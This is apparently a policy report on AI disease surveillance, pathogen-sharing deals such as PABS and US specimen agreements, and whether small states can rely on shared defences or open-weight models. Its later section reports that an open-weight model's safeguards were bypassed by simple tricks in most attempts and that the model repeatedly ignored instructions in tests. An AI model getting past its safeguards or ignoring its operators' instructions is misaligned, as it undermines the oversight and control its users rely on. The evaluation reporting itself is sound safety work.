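More than 110 WHO member states used EIOS by October 2025, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. They include 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region. Coverage has been thinner elsewhere. In December 2023, only five member states in the Western Pacific had joined. WHO had trained 4,500 people by the end of 2024, about 40 for each country now using the system, though some have surely changed jobs since.

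Having an account also doesn't guarantee that officials can use the results. *West African Policy Dialogue* notes that EIOS does not yet connect to other surveillance systems in the African region. An official who sees a worrying news story in EIOS has to look up clinic reports separately.

Language is another gap. Medialdea Carrera and colleagues point out that people in many outbreak-prone places speak languages that AI handles badly because little text exists to train it on. African research groups such as Masakhane and GalsenAI are building language tools to close this gap. Local radio is particularly important because only 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024, compared with 91% in Europe, according to International Telecommunication Union estimates. EIOS can now transcribe and translate broadcasts, but so far it monitors local radio in only some African countries.

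Where few people report online, a disease map may show no alerts because there is no outbreak or because nobody has written about one. The West African Ebola epidemic began in a Guinean village in December 2013. HealthMap found a news report of a strange fever on 14 March 2014, nine days before WHO announced the outbreak, a lead that the system's admirers often cite. The virus had by then been spreading for about three months, and Guinean health officials already knew something was wrong.

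Laboratory capacity also limits how far AI surveillance reaches. Africa has 22 of the world's 25 national health systems most vulnerable to infectious disease, according to *Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa*. In March 2026 an unexplained illness in Burundi affected 35 people and killed five. Tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative, so officials sent samples to the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) for metagenomic sequencing. The DRC is one of the poorest countries, but its national laboratory in Kinshasa has handled many Ebola outbreaks and can do work that neighbouring countries can't.

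### A smaller WHO

Much of this depends on WHO, which has lost its largest donor, the United States. The US announced its withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Argentina said in February 2025 that it would also leave. That May, WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. In November 2025, WHO expected its workforce to shrink by nearly a quarter by mid-2026.

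EIOS is probably fairly safe from cuts, because software costs little to run and Germany has generously supported the Berlin centre that hosts it. Cuts to WHO's offices in poorer countries would do more harm, because their staff check whether reports are true.

WHO has nonetheless become more ambitious. In October 2026 it set a goal that by 2030 every country will be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026). The year's main outbreak shows that this goal is still far off.

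### Whether an alert helped in the DRC

On 5 May 2026, WHO's office in the DRC noticed social media reports of an unexplained illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-east. Four health workers had died there within four days. Monitoring public sources had produced an alert, but it came late. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) quotes a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened local people since 30 March. WHO's regional director said in August that the virus's genomes suggested the Ebola outbreak had started as early as February.

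The provincial laboratory then tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rarer relative of the one that usually causes Ebola, and the laboratory's standard test can't detect it. Staff sent samples to Kinshasa, where the national laboratory found the virus on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

An earlier alert might therefore have achieved little. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) lists four other clusters or suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever that BEACON reported in the DRC and nearby countries in March and April. Investigators looked into all four, but early tests found no cause in three, and nobody published a result for the fourth. Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that any of the four belonged to this outbreak, and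 such clusters often turn out to be common diseases. Still, if EIOS had flagged Mongbwalu in March, the same test would probably have given the same false reassurance.

Doctors might have suspected Ebola without a test. *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (Kapila, 2026) argues that the deaths of four health workers were a classic warning, because malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients, not the people caring for them. Kapila also thinks that cuts in aid to the health system explain part of the failure, and that the evidence for blaming armed conflict in the region is weaker.

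Uganda did much better than the DRC with the same virus. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* that Uganda took six days to detect the outbreak, less than one day to notify the authorities and two days to complete the first response. The WHO target allows seven days, one day and seven days for these steps. By mid-June, Uganda had 19 confirmed cases and the DRC had 896. Uganda's task was easier because it faced only a few imported cases and no fighting hindered the response, but it also had a laboratory that could identify the virus.

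A rough way to compare these delays is to assume that cases double every two weeks. Cutting detection from seven days to two, as Koua describes, would then leave an outbreak about 22% smaller when the response began. Removing the ten days between the alert in the DRC and the laboratory's result would have left that outbreak about 39% smaller. Catching it at the end of February, about nine weeks before the alert, would have left it less than a twentieth as large. These gains all assume that the response starts earlier too.

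In the DRC, knowing where the disease is has not been enough to stop it. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up only 79 to 84% of patients' contacts each week, short of the 95% target, because of violence, poor transport and lack of money. There was also no licensed vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo when the outbreak began.

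An alert still has some value to a state in that position, because the government can ask for help and its neighbours can prepare. But most of the direct benefit goes to other countries. The state itself would gain less from more AI to read the news than from provincial laboratories with a wider range of tests, a reliable way to move samples, and enough staff to trace contacts. A wider range of tests also matters for deliberate attacks, since an attacker could choose or alter a pathogen so that common tests miss it.

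A supplier could check whether its help was working by sending unlabelled, harmless samples of an unusual virus to provincial clinics and timing how long the health ministry took to identify it.

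## What countries receive for sharing pathogen samples and data

Biological defence depends far more than cybersecurity on what the recipient supplies in return. To make a test or a vaccine for a new virus, scientists need a sample from a patient, or at least the virus's genetic sequence, and these usually come from the country where the outbreak began. A foreign company can find a flaw in widely used software without help from the countries that use it, although some security products also learn from their customers' infected files. A state that received disease surveillance for forgoing frontier AI would also be supplying valuable samples and data, and governments have argued for almost twenty years about what countries should get for sharing them.

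### Indonesia and the influenza framework

For decades, laboratories around the world sent influenza samples free of charge to a network run by WHO. The network's reference laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which by then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, objected that Indonesia was giving away the virus and might not be able to afford the vaccine.

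Without the samples, scientists abroad could not easily tell whether the virus was getting better at spreading between people. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic, so nobody knows how much harm the refusal could have done. But the 2009 swine flu pandemic confirmed Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, and WHO had to rely on donations. It eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many of the doses arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

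WHO's members responded in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic. A standard contract governs transfers between laboratories inside WHO's network. Companies outside the network sign a different contract with WHO before they receive samples. A vaccine or antiviral maker must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay WHO $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010.

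The payments have funded laboratories, surveillance and training in developing countries, so countries that share samples have received benefits without waiting for a pandemic. More than a dozen vaccine makers have signed contracts to supply vaccine in an influenza pandemic, but these promises are untested because there has not been one since 2009. A manufacturer's government could also restrict exports. In 2021 India held back COVID-19 vaccine during its own outbreak, although poorer countries were counting on the doses.

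### Samples, sequences and the Nagoya Protocol

For most other pathogens, the terms depend on the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources that took effect in 2014. The law institute BIICL explains that countries have sovereign rights over pathogens isolated in their territory, so outsiders need the country's consent and must agree terms with it. Governments drew up these rules mainly to protect their plants and animals. *Pathogen Sharing* (2023), by the law firm Covington, describes the result as a patchwork of national laws that also covers pathogens. The firm's comments came from a webinar sponsored by the drug industry's international federation. The protocol requires governments to consider health emergencies but does not oblige them to release samples quickly.

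Sequences are harder to govern than samples. The protocol applies to genetic material, and governments disagree about whether that includes sequences read from it. The influenza framework has a similar gap because its contracts apply to companies that receive the physical virus, which companies increasingly don't need. The first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after the coronavirus's sequence was released online (Fletcher 2023, *Pathogen Sharing*).

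Anyone can copy a genetic sequence once it is public, and a company may compare thousands before designing a product. A country that supplied one of them would struggle to prove that its sequence mattered. In 2024, governments agreed that large companies profiting from genetic sequences should pay into a new fund, but they left payment voluntary.

### How South Africa paid for reporting Omicron

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists reported a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. That evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the EU and the United States quickly imposed restrictions. South Africa's government said the bans amounted to punishing it for its advanced sequencing. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's announcement.

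The bans came at the start of South Africa's main tourist season, and cancelled flights threatened deliveries of the chemicals its laboratories needed for sequencing. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

South Africa went on publishing sequences even though its openness had hurt it, so such harm doesn't stop every country from sharing. A government with fewer independent scientists might decide differently next time. The influenza framework's benefits would not help such a government much, since a share of future vaccine doesn't replace lost tourism. AI surveillance also makes it less useful to conceal an outbreak, because foreign systems may detect it from local news. But that detection could lead to a travel ban before the country has confirmed the disease.

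### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its Article 12 calls for countries to share pathogens quickly and to share the benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic, each manufacturer that takes part would give WHO access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least half of that and offer WHO the rest at affordable prices.

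Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that would have given two doses each to about 1.1 billion people. If the makers who signed up had produced only half the world's supply, a fifth of their output would have covered about 550 million people.

Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. Greenup and Morich (2025) explain in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and that the agreement needs 60 countries to take effect. Negotiators missed the first deadline, in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

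*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) compares the two proposals that have dominated the talks since July. One, from African countries, is a "federated model" in which each country or region keeps its own samples and data. Before sending in a query, a company would have to sign a contract with WHO and accept the holder's terms, and it would receive only the results. The contract would commit the company to donate 10% of any resulting products and supply another 10% at cost.

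The EU's proposal, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences through many channels. It would let the country that provides a pathogen choose one of three color-coded levels of access. Under green, users get the material with no benefit-sharing conditions. Under orange, they promise to sign a contract later, and under red, they have to sign before they receive anything.

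James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks neither form of control over access gives providers reliable leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that a company that dislikes one country's terms can often get the pathogen from another source, and that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical. Love proposes that governments require manufacturers seeking approval to sell a pandemic product to have a contract with WHO.

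| | African federated model | EU hybrid model | Love's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data sit | With the country or a regional body | In databases that WHO recognises, some of them open | Wherever scientists choose to share them |
| When a company must commit | Before access | Before access, later or never, as the provider chooses | When it seeks to sell a product |
| Main weakness | A company may get the same pathogen elsewhere | Companies may favour providers that ask for nothing | It depends on governments with large markets enforcing it |

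Critics of the federated model also expect it to slow research. African negotiators reply that federated queries in a European genomics project spanning 22 countries already take only about 5 to 30 minutes. That would be fast enough for most research if each country's computers stay online and its staff can deal with problems, but many of the laboratories can't yet guarantee either.

Love's approach seems the hardest for a company to avoid, because a vaccine maker can find another source of a virus much more easily than it can give up the European market. But a provider could not directly enforce the rule, and if importing governments stopped enforcing it, the provider would already have shared its data.

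The two sides also disagree about what kind of exchange this is. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach", and Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, answered in September, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma*). At the start of the November round, Algeria repeated for the African group that access and benefits must be inseparable (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

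According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, databases that meet common standards, legally binding contracts, and permanent identifiers linking a sequence to the sample it came from. These elements are no longer in serious dispute, but governments still disagree about when a company's obligations begin, whether users can download raw data or stay anonymous, and whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms. The draft that negotiators considered in the autumn also left room to exclude influenza, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

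The November round did not settle the annex either. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target. Of the two frontier states, China belongs to the group that Indonesia spoke for, while the United States has left WHO and is making its own arrangements.

### Samples and data in return for American aid

In September 2025 the United States began replacing much of its health aid with bilateral agreements. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes them as five-year plans under which American funding falls and the partner country spends more of its own money. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed by October 2026. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Imray and Zimba, 2026) reports that at least nine African countries have also agreed to send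 the United States specimens and related data within five days of a request.

The US can pass the material to American companies and other organisations. The U.S. Government's *Malawi Health and Medical Cooperation Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) allows up to ten such recipients. Its *Nigeria Health Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) specifies no number in the equivalent clause. Both countries get written notice when the US passes a specimen on.

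The benefits to the providing country are much less certain. It gets priority for a resulting medicine only after American domestic needs, subject to available funds, and it has to pay. The clause also covers only products developed "primarily" from that country's material. The word "primarily" appears in the Malawian and Nigerian texts and in the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025). If a vaccine maker drew equally on sequences from five countries, none could easily claim that the vaccine came primarily from its own.

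Health Policy Watch's *Former DOGE Official Driving US Bilateral Health Agreements With African Countries* reports that the United States wanted the specimen commitments to last 25 years, although the funding lasts five. A country could therefore owe samples for 20 years after the aid ends. Bass notes in *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement* that the template has no provision for reciprocity.

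Governments have responded in very different ways:

| Country | What it agreed to | What happened to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi and Nigeria | Specimen sharing, with notice when the US passes samples on | Both have five-year health agreements |
| Kenya | No specimen agreement; health data on request, with regulators' approval | About $1.6 billion over five years, after a court delay |
| Tanzania | A health agreement without specimen sharing | Signed in July 2026 |
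| Zambia | A revised agreement without specimens or individual patient data | $1.5 billion over five years, according to its health minister |
| Ghana | Refused in April 2026 | No health agreement |
| Zimbabwe | Refused in February 2026 | The US announced an end to all health aid in September |

Zimbabwe's spokesman, Nick Mangwana, complained that the country would supply the raw materials for science without any assurance that it would get the products. Indonesia made a similar complaint in 2007. Ghana objected mostly to the demand for data. You, Gao and Xu (2026), in *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa*, report that Washington wanted 25 years of citizens' health records and wanted ten American organisations to have access without Ghana approving each use. They write for Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with reason to make American aid look bad, but the Center for Global Development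 also says that Ghana and Zimbabwe withdrew over data and specimens.

Zambia did better by holding out. An earlier draft of its health deal with the United States would have committed it to share information on dangerous pathogens for 25 years in return for about $1 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*. Zambia ended up with more money and neither of the clauses it disliked most. But the United States had also wanted access to Zambian minerals, so Zambia may have given up something else in return. Tanzania also kept control of its samples, according to Ratevosian's *Two Countries, Two Very Different Futures for U.S. Global Health Cooperation*. The United States will evidently sign a deal without getting samples when a government insists, but patients can lose a great deal if negotiations fail, as they did in Zimbabwe.

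Opponents in Kenya challenged the country's health deal with the US in court. The government signed the deal in December 2025 and said it would share data only if regulators approved and the data concerned work the US supported, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. The High Court suspended the deal two weeks later, after opponents raised concerns about privacy and Parliament's role. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. It reasoned that interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria could cause deaths, while the court could still rule on the constitutional questions later, according to Capital FM's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026).

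That reasoning would apply to many aid agreements. Once patients depend on the money, judges will hesitate to stop the payments, even if the government may have had no right to accept the terms. The privacy case was still ongoing in late November, when the American envoy said that the patient data were anonymised (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026).

### Who would own a model trained on shared data

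An AI company might want sequences and clinic reports to train a model that predicts outbreaks or designs vaccines. A permanent identifier can stay with a sequence as it moves between databases, but it is lost in training, which turns millions of sequences into one set of weights. By 2023 the GISAID database held more than 15 million coronavirus genomes, so a country that had supplied 150,000 of them would have contributed about 1%. That country would have a weak case that a model trained on the database was made "primarily" from its data, and a model may not count as the kind of product the American agreements cover.

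*Forces of Law 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, says there are "no established answers" about what a partner in a life-science deal keeps when its data have shaped someone else's model. Without a settled commercial rule to follow, a health ministry needs to specify in its contract what it will keep.

Keeping the data in the country solves only part of the problem, because a company could still obtain much of their value. The federated approach would let only results leave the country, but a company could send an AI model to the data, train it there and take away the improved weights. A ministry could ask for a permanent licence to run any model trained this way, including later versions, or could let outsiders query its data but not train on them.

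Some regions are building their own systems. PathGen, a planned Asian platform, would train and run its models within the region, according to The Edge Singapore. But it would use Amazon's cloud, so the CLOUD Act might still let an American court reach the data. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention leads AGARI, a pathogen genomics platform. ASLM, a laboratory medicine association that helped develop AGARI, presents it as secure and under African control in *Building the future of pandemic preparedness*. African laboratories can now produce many more sequences themselves, but Mboowa, Tessema and colleagues (2024) found in *Africa in the era of pathogen genomics* that they still face barriers to analysing and using the sequences promptly. Tools that do this work locally would probably be more useful to them than another foreign database.

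### Alerts, tools and medicines

Whoever runs a surveillance model can see its alerts before the country they concern does. The American agreements already require partners to report an outbreak to the United States within a day of detecting it. They don't forbid partners from telling WHO, but South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) argues that they effectively give the United States priority.

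After Omicron, a government might reasonably want to see an alert about its own territory first. A supplier could send it to the health ministry at once and to everyone else 24 hours later, giving officials time to check the report and prepare for travel bans. The delay would do other countries little harm, since an outbreak whose cases double every two weeks grows by about 5% in a day. The rule would need an exception for a ministry that held up alerts, because repeated delays would soon do far more harm.

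Countries that share samples and data can count most on receiving warnings. They have also received tools and training through the influenza framework's yearly payments and American funding for laboratories and surveillance. Medicines are the least certain benefit, and a promised share of production is worth nothing if nobody makes the product. When Bundibugyo broke out in 2026, there was no licensed vaccine for the DRC to claim a share of, however quickly its scientists shared the virus.

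If a supplier of shared defences copied the American agreements and made samples a condition of surveillance tools, a state that had already given up frontier AI for those tools would have to provide samples as well. The supplier could instead buy the samples under a separate contract, with yearly payments for laboratories as in the influenza framework. The obligation to share would end when the payments stopped.

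## Whether shared defences can replace a national AI capability

A state that gets good terms for its samples, a steady supply of updates and help installing them may still have uses for AI that no foreign supplier can serve. Shared defences suit work in which both sides want the same result and the recipient has little to hide. Patching fits best. Detecting intruders and watching for outbreaks mostly fit too, although both give the supplier some information about the state's networks or clinics.

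Sharing arrangements do not suit intelligence work. An analyst who asks a foreign company's model to summarise reports on a neighbour's troops reveals to the company, and perhaps to its government, what the state is watching. Military planning raises the same problem, and the supplier might also side with the neighbour or cut off the service to prevent a war. The US government guards against similar risks. Woodward and Rogoyski point to a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that requires American national security bodies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

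Shared defences can help deter an attack, but only by making it less likely to succeed. They don't let a state threaten retaliation. Most small states already depend on allies for that, so forgoing frontier AI may not weaken their deterrence much.

A state also needs people who can judge what its supplier tells it, for example whether a new model is as good as the last one. States without frontier developers can do this work. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and published the results on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

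How good a state's own AI has to be depends on its adversaries. A state that sorts intercepted messages with last year's model is not at much of a disadvantage against a neighbour that has nothing better. It could be at a serious disadvantage against a state with frontier AI, but very few governments could solve that by building a frontier model themselves.

### Why nearly every state is priced out of the frontier

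Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, set out what it would cost a state to build frontier AI. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, a state that spent $300 million on a run this year would need about $1 billion next year and $3.7 billion the year after to keep its place. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The state would also need researchers whom the leading companies pay very highly, and the know-how those companies have built up.

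Older capabilities quickly get cheaper to reproduce. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build a model about a year behind the frontier, but it may face attackers who use the latest models.

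Woodward and Rogoyski take several figures from the Sovereign AI Index, in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. They used the April 2026 edition, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* updates it to August:

| | As Woodward and Rogoyski report it | August edition |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for frontier AI in the US and China | About 90% | 90% |
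| Top-ranked models from the US and China | All 50 | "Virtually all" |
| Projects with a foreign partner | About 70% | Just over 60% |
| Share of those with an American partner | Four-fifths | Four-fifths |
| The UAE and Japan's share of disclosed spending | Over two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds |

The figures are broadly correct, but the two sources are not independent evidence for the 90%, because both rely on an analysis that Epoch AI published in June 2025. The figure is therefore also older than it appears.

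Foreign partnerships have fallen, but the fall is easy to overstate. About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, but such projects can still run on imported chips, and NVIDIA alone supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. The number of projects has grown quickly, from 139 in April, according to Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), to 184 in 67 countries, though 40% of those countries have only one project. The ten countries that joined the index in the first half of the year, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, all have low or middle incomes, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

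Spending alone has not made countries independent in AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier cluster needs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can pay for computers and testers but can't buy guaranteed access to American models.

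### What a small state could afford

Most states can afford to run a model that somebody else trained. Engineers call this inference, and it needs far fewer chips than training. Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of control within reach of a state that starts with little or nothing, and describe the costs as orders of magnitude only:

| Form of control | What the state gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
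| Inference | Its own computers, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and governance | Authority over its data, and a legal right to audit the AI systems it uses | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to its languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model |
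| Evaluation and talent | Its own tests of models, and people who can run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

An adapted or domestically trained model can be useful without being close to the frontier. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, it does this better than one of Meta's models.

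Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model would partly suffice for cyber defence. Sorting logs, writing detection rules, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code mostly don't require the newest model. But they call such a model "a floor, not parity", because attackers can use better models by getting round the safeguards on commercial services. A lasting gap would add to the advantages attackers already have.

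The evidence has acknowledged limits. Much of the evidence about attacks run by AI comes from one company's account of how people misused its own model, and the generalisations about cutoffs rest on the single case of June 2026. The cost figures are also uncertain. If they are wrong by a factor of three, a small state still could not afford frontier AI, but the error could determine whether it can afford its own computers.

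They also consider that AI's hacking ability might level off, which would keep an older model useful for longer. AISI's December test, in which the newest models broke into a hardened network every time, makes a plateau harder to count on.

### How good an open-weight fallback would be

The best public evidence on fallbacks comes from tests of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

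One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, from reaching the flawed code to running commands of its choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran commands of its choice, which the strongest closed models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

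The evaluators ran the closed American models with their safeguards off, so the comparison shows the most those models can do. An ordinary foreign customer gets a version that refuses some of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A ministry testing its own network might therefore find that Kimi K3, though weaker, refuses less of the work.

Both tests also measure attacking ability, so the result of zero out of 41 is weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 would write patches or sort alerts. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful comparison of open and closed models on defensive work, and a state choosing a fallback would need one.

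Newer open-weight models have since overtaken Kimi K3. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. In June, Anthropic had not expected other companies to reach that level before December. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with its maker, Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found a clear advance. Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's long attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex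 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. A ministry that ran it would have to limit what the model could reach, using logins with narrow permissions, separated networks and a way to disconnect it. Woodward and Rogoyski regard such containment as a skill that any organisation can practise without owning a frontier model.

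Open-weight models have not clearly caught up with the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months for models released up to June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a different index, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the gap in general ability has averaged only about four months since January.

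A state that fell back on open-weight models would therefore have roughly the same capability as criminals who download them, and would trail a frontier state by half a year or more. That gap matters a good deal when frontier models improve as much as they did between April and December.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. These would cost $2 to 3 million at the price per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for large clusters, though a small buyer would probably pay more. Smaller models need less hardware. AISI estimated that a long attack on its test network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with closed models from Anthropic.

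A state should also store the weights itself, so that it still has a copy if distribution is restricted. Reports in July suggested that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others publicly defended open models, arguing that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers', while two of the leading closed-model developers argued the opposite in Washington that week. The state should check that it may legally use its copy, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

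### Three portfolios for a small state

A small state could rely on shared defences, a national fallback, or both. These options can be compared using the earlier illustration, in which shared defences prevent half of a state's losses and a national programme costing $200 million a year prevents 30%. Woodward and Rogoyski's ranges suggest that a fallback built on open-weight models could cost much less. Computers worth $100 million that last four years cost $25 million a year. Adding $30 million a year for testers and other staff and $5 million a year for adapting models brings the total to $60 million a year.

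If the state has both, it uses the shared defences while the supply lasts and the fallback when it stops. Let r be the chance that the supply continues, n the share of losses the fallback prevents, A the yearly loss from attacks and C the fallback's yearly cost. Adding a fallback to free shared defences is worth the money when:

(1 − r)·n·A > C

The table gives the net saving in a year, assuming that the cheaper fallback still prevents 30% of losses.

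| Yearly loss from attacks | Chance that supply continues | Shared defences alone | Fallback alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 90% | $90 million | $0 | $36 million |
| $1 billion | 90% | $450 million | $240 million | $420 million |
| $1 billion | 70% | $350 million | $240 million | $380 million |
| $5 billion | 90% | $2.25 billion | $1.44 billion | $2.34 billion |

Shared defences alone are enough for a state that worries mainly about criminals, has modest losses and has a fairly dependable supplier. That probably describes many small states. Such a state would still need a few people who can check the supplier's claims, perhaps using tests that Britain or Japan publishes.

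The 70% row shows how quickly the answer can change. It matches the earlier case of a supplier that fails half the time in a crisis. For a state that expects to be cut off at the worst moments, both together are the better choice.

Relying only on a stored open-weight model as a fallback makes sense mainly when the state fears the supplier or the supplier wants too much in return. The fallback is enough if likely attackers have nothing better than open-weight models and the state's staff are good enough to run one. It also depends on companies continuing to release new models openly, which the state cannot control. If they stopped, the stored model would fall further and further behind.

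States that can afford it should probably combine shared defences with a national AI capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "partial sovereignty" and argues that countries already build AI this way. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using two suppliers in different frontier states, running an open-weight model at home, and regularly rehearsing the switch between them. A cutoff would then weaken the state's defences without removing them. A further benefit, which the table leaves out, is that the staff who run the local model could give it the same code as the supplier's tool and investigate any serious flaw that only one of them reports.

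States too small for a fallback of their own could share one. If ten states, each with yearly losses of $200 million, split the $60 million cost equally, each would pay $6 million. The fallback would save each state the same amount if the chance of supply were 90%, and $18 million, three times its share of the cost, if the chance were 70%. This assumes that the shared system costs no more than one built for a single state, and that ten governments can agree on whose emergency comes first.

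None of the three provides intelligence or military tools equal to a frontier state's. A government that considers such tools essential has a reason to refuse the whole bargain, but only if it could realistically build them.

### Whether a local model would break the promise

If a state's promise not to develop frontier AI covers only training, the state can still run an open-weight model. It downloads a model that already exists, so the number of frontier models does not grow. The state's copy also adds little risk of theft, since attackers can download the same file.

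The computing involved is also far too small to hide a frontier programme. Suppose the promise limited each training run to 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in the abandoned American rule on model exports. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a 64-chip installation would take about 124 years to reach the limit, while a cluster of 100,000 chips would take about a month. An inspector could therefore check compliance mostly by counting chips.

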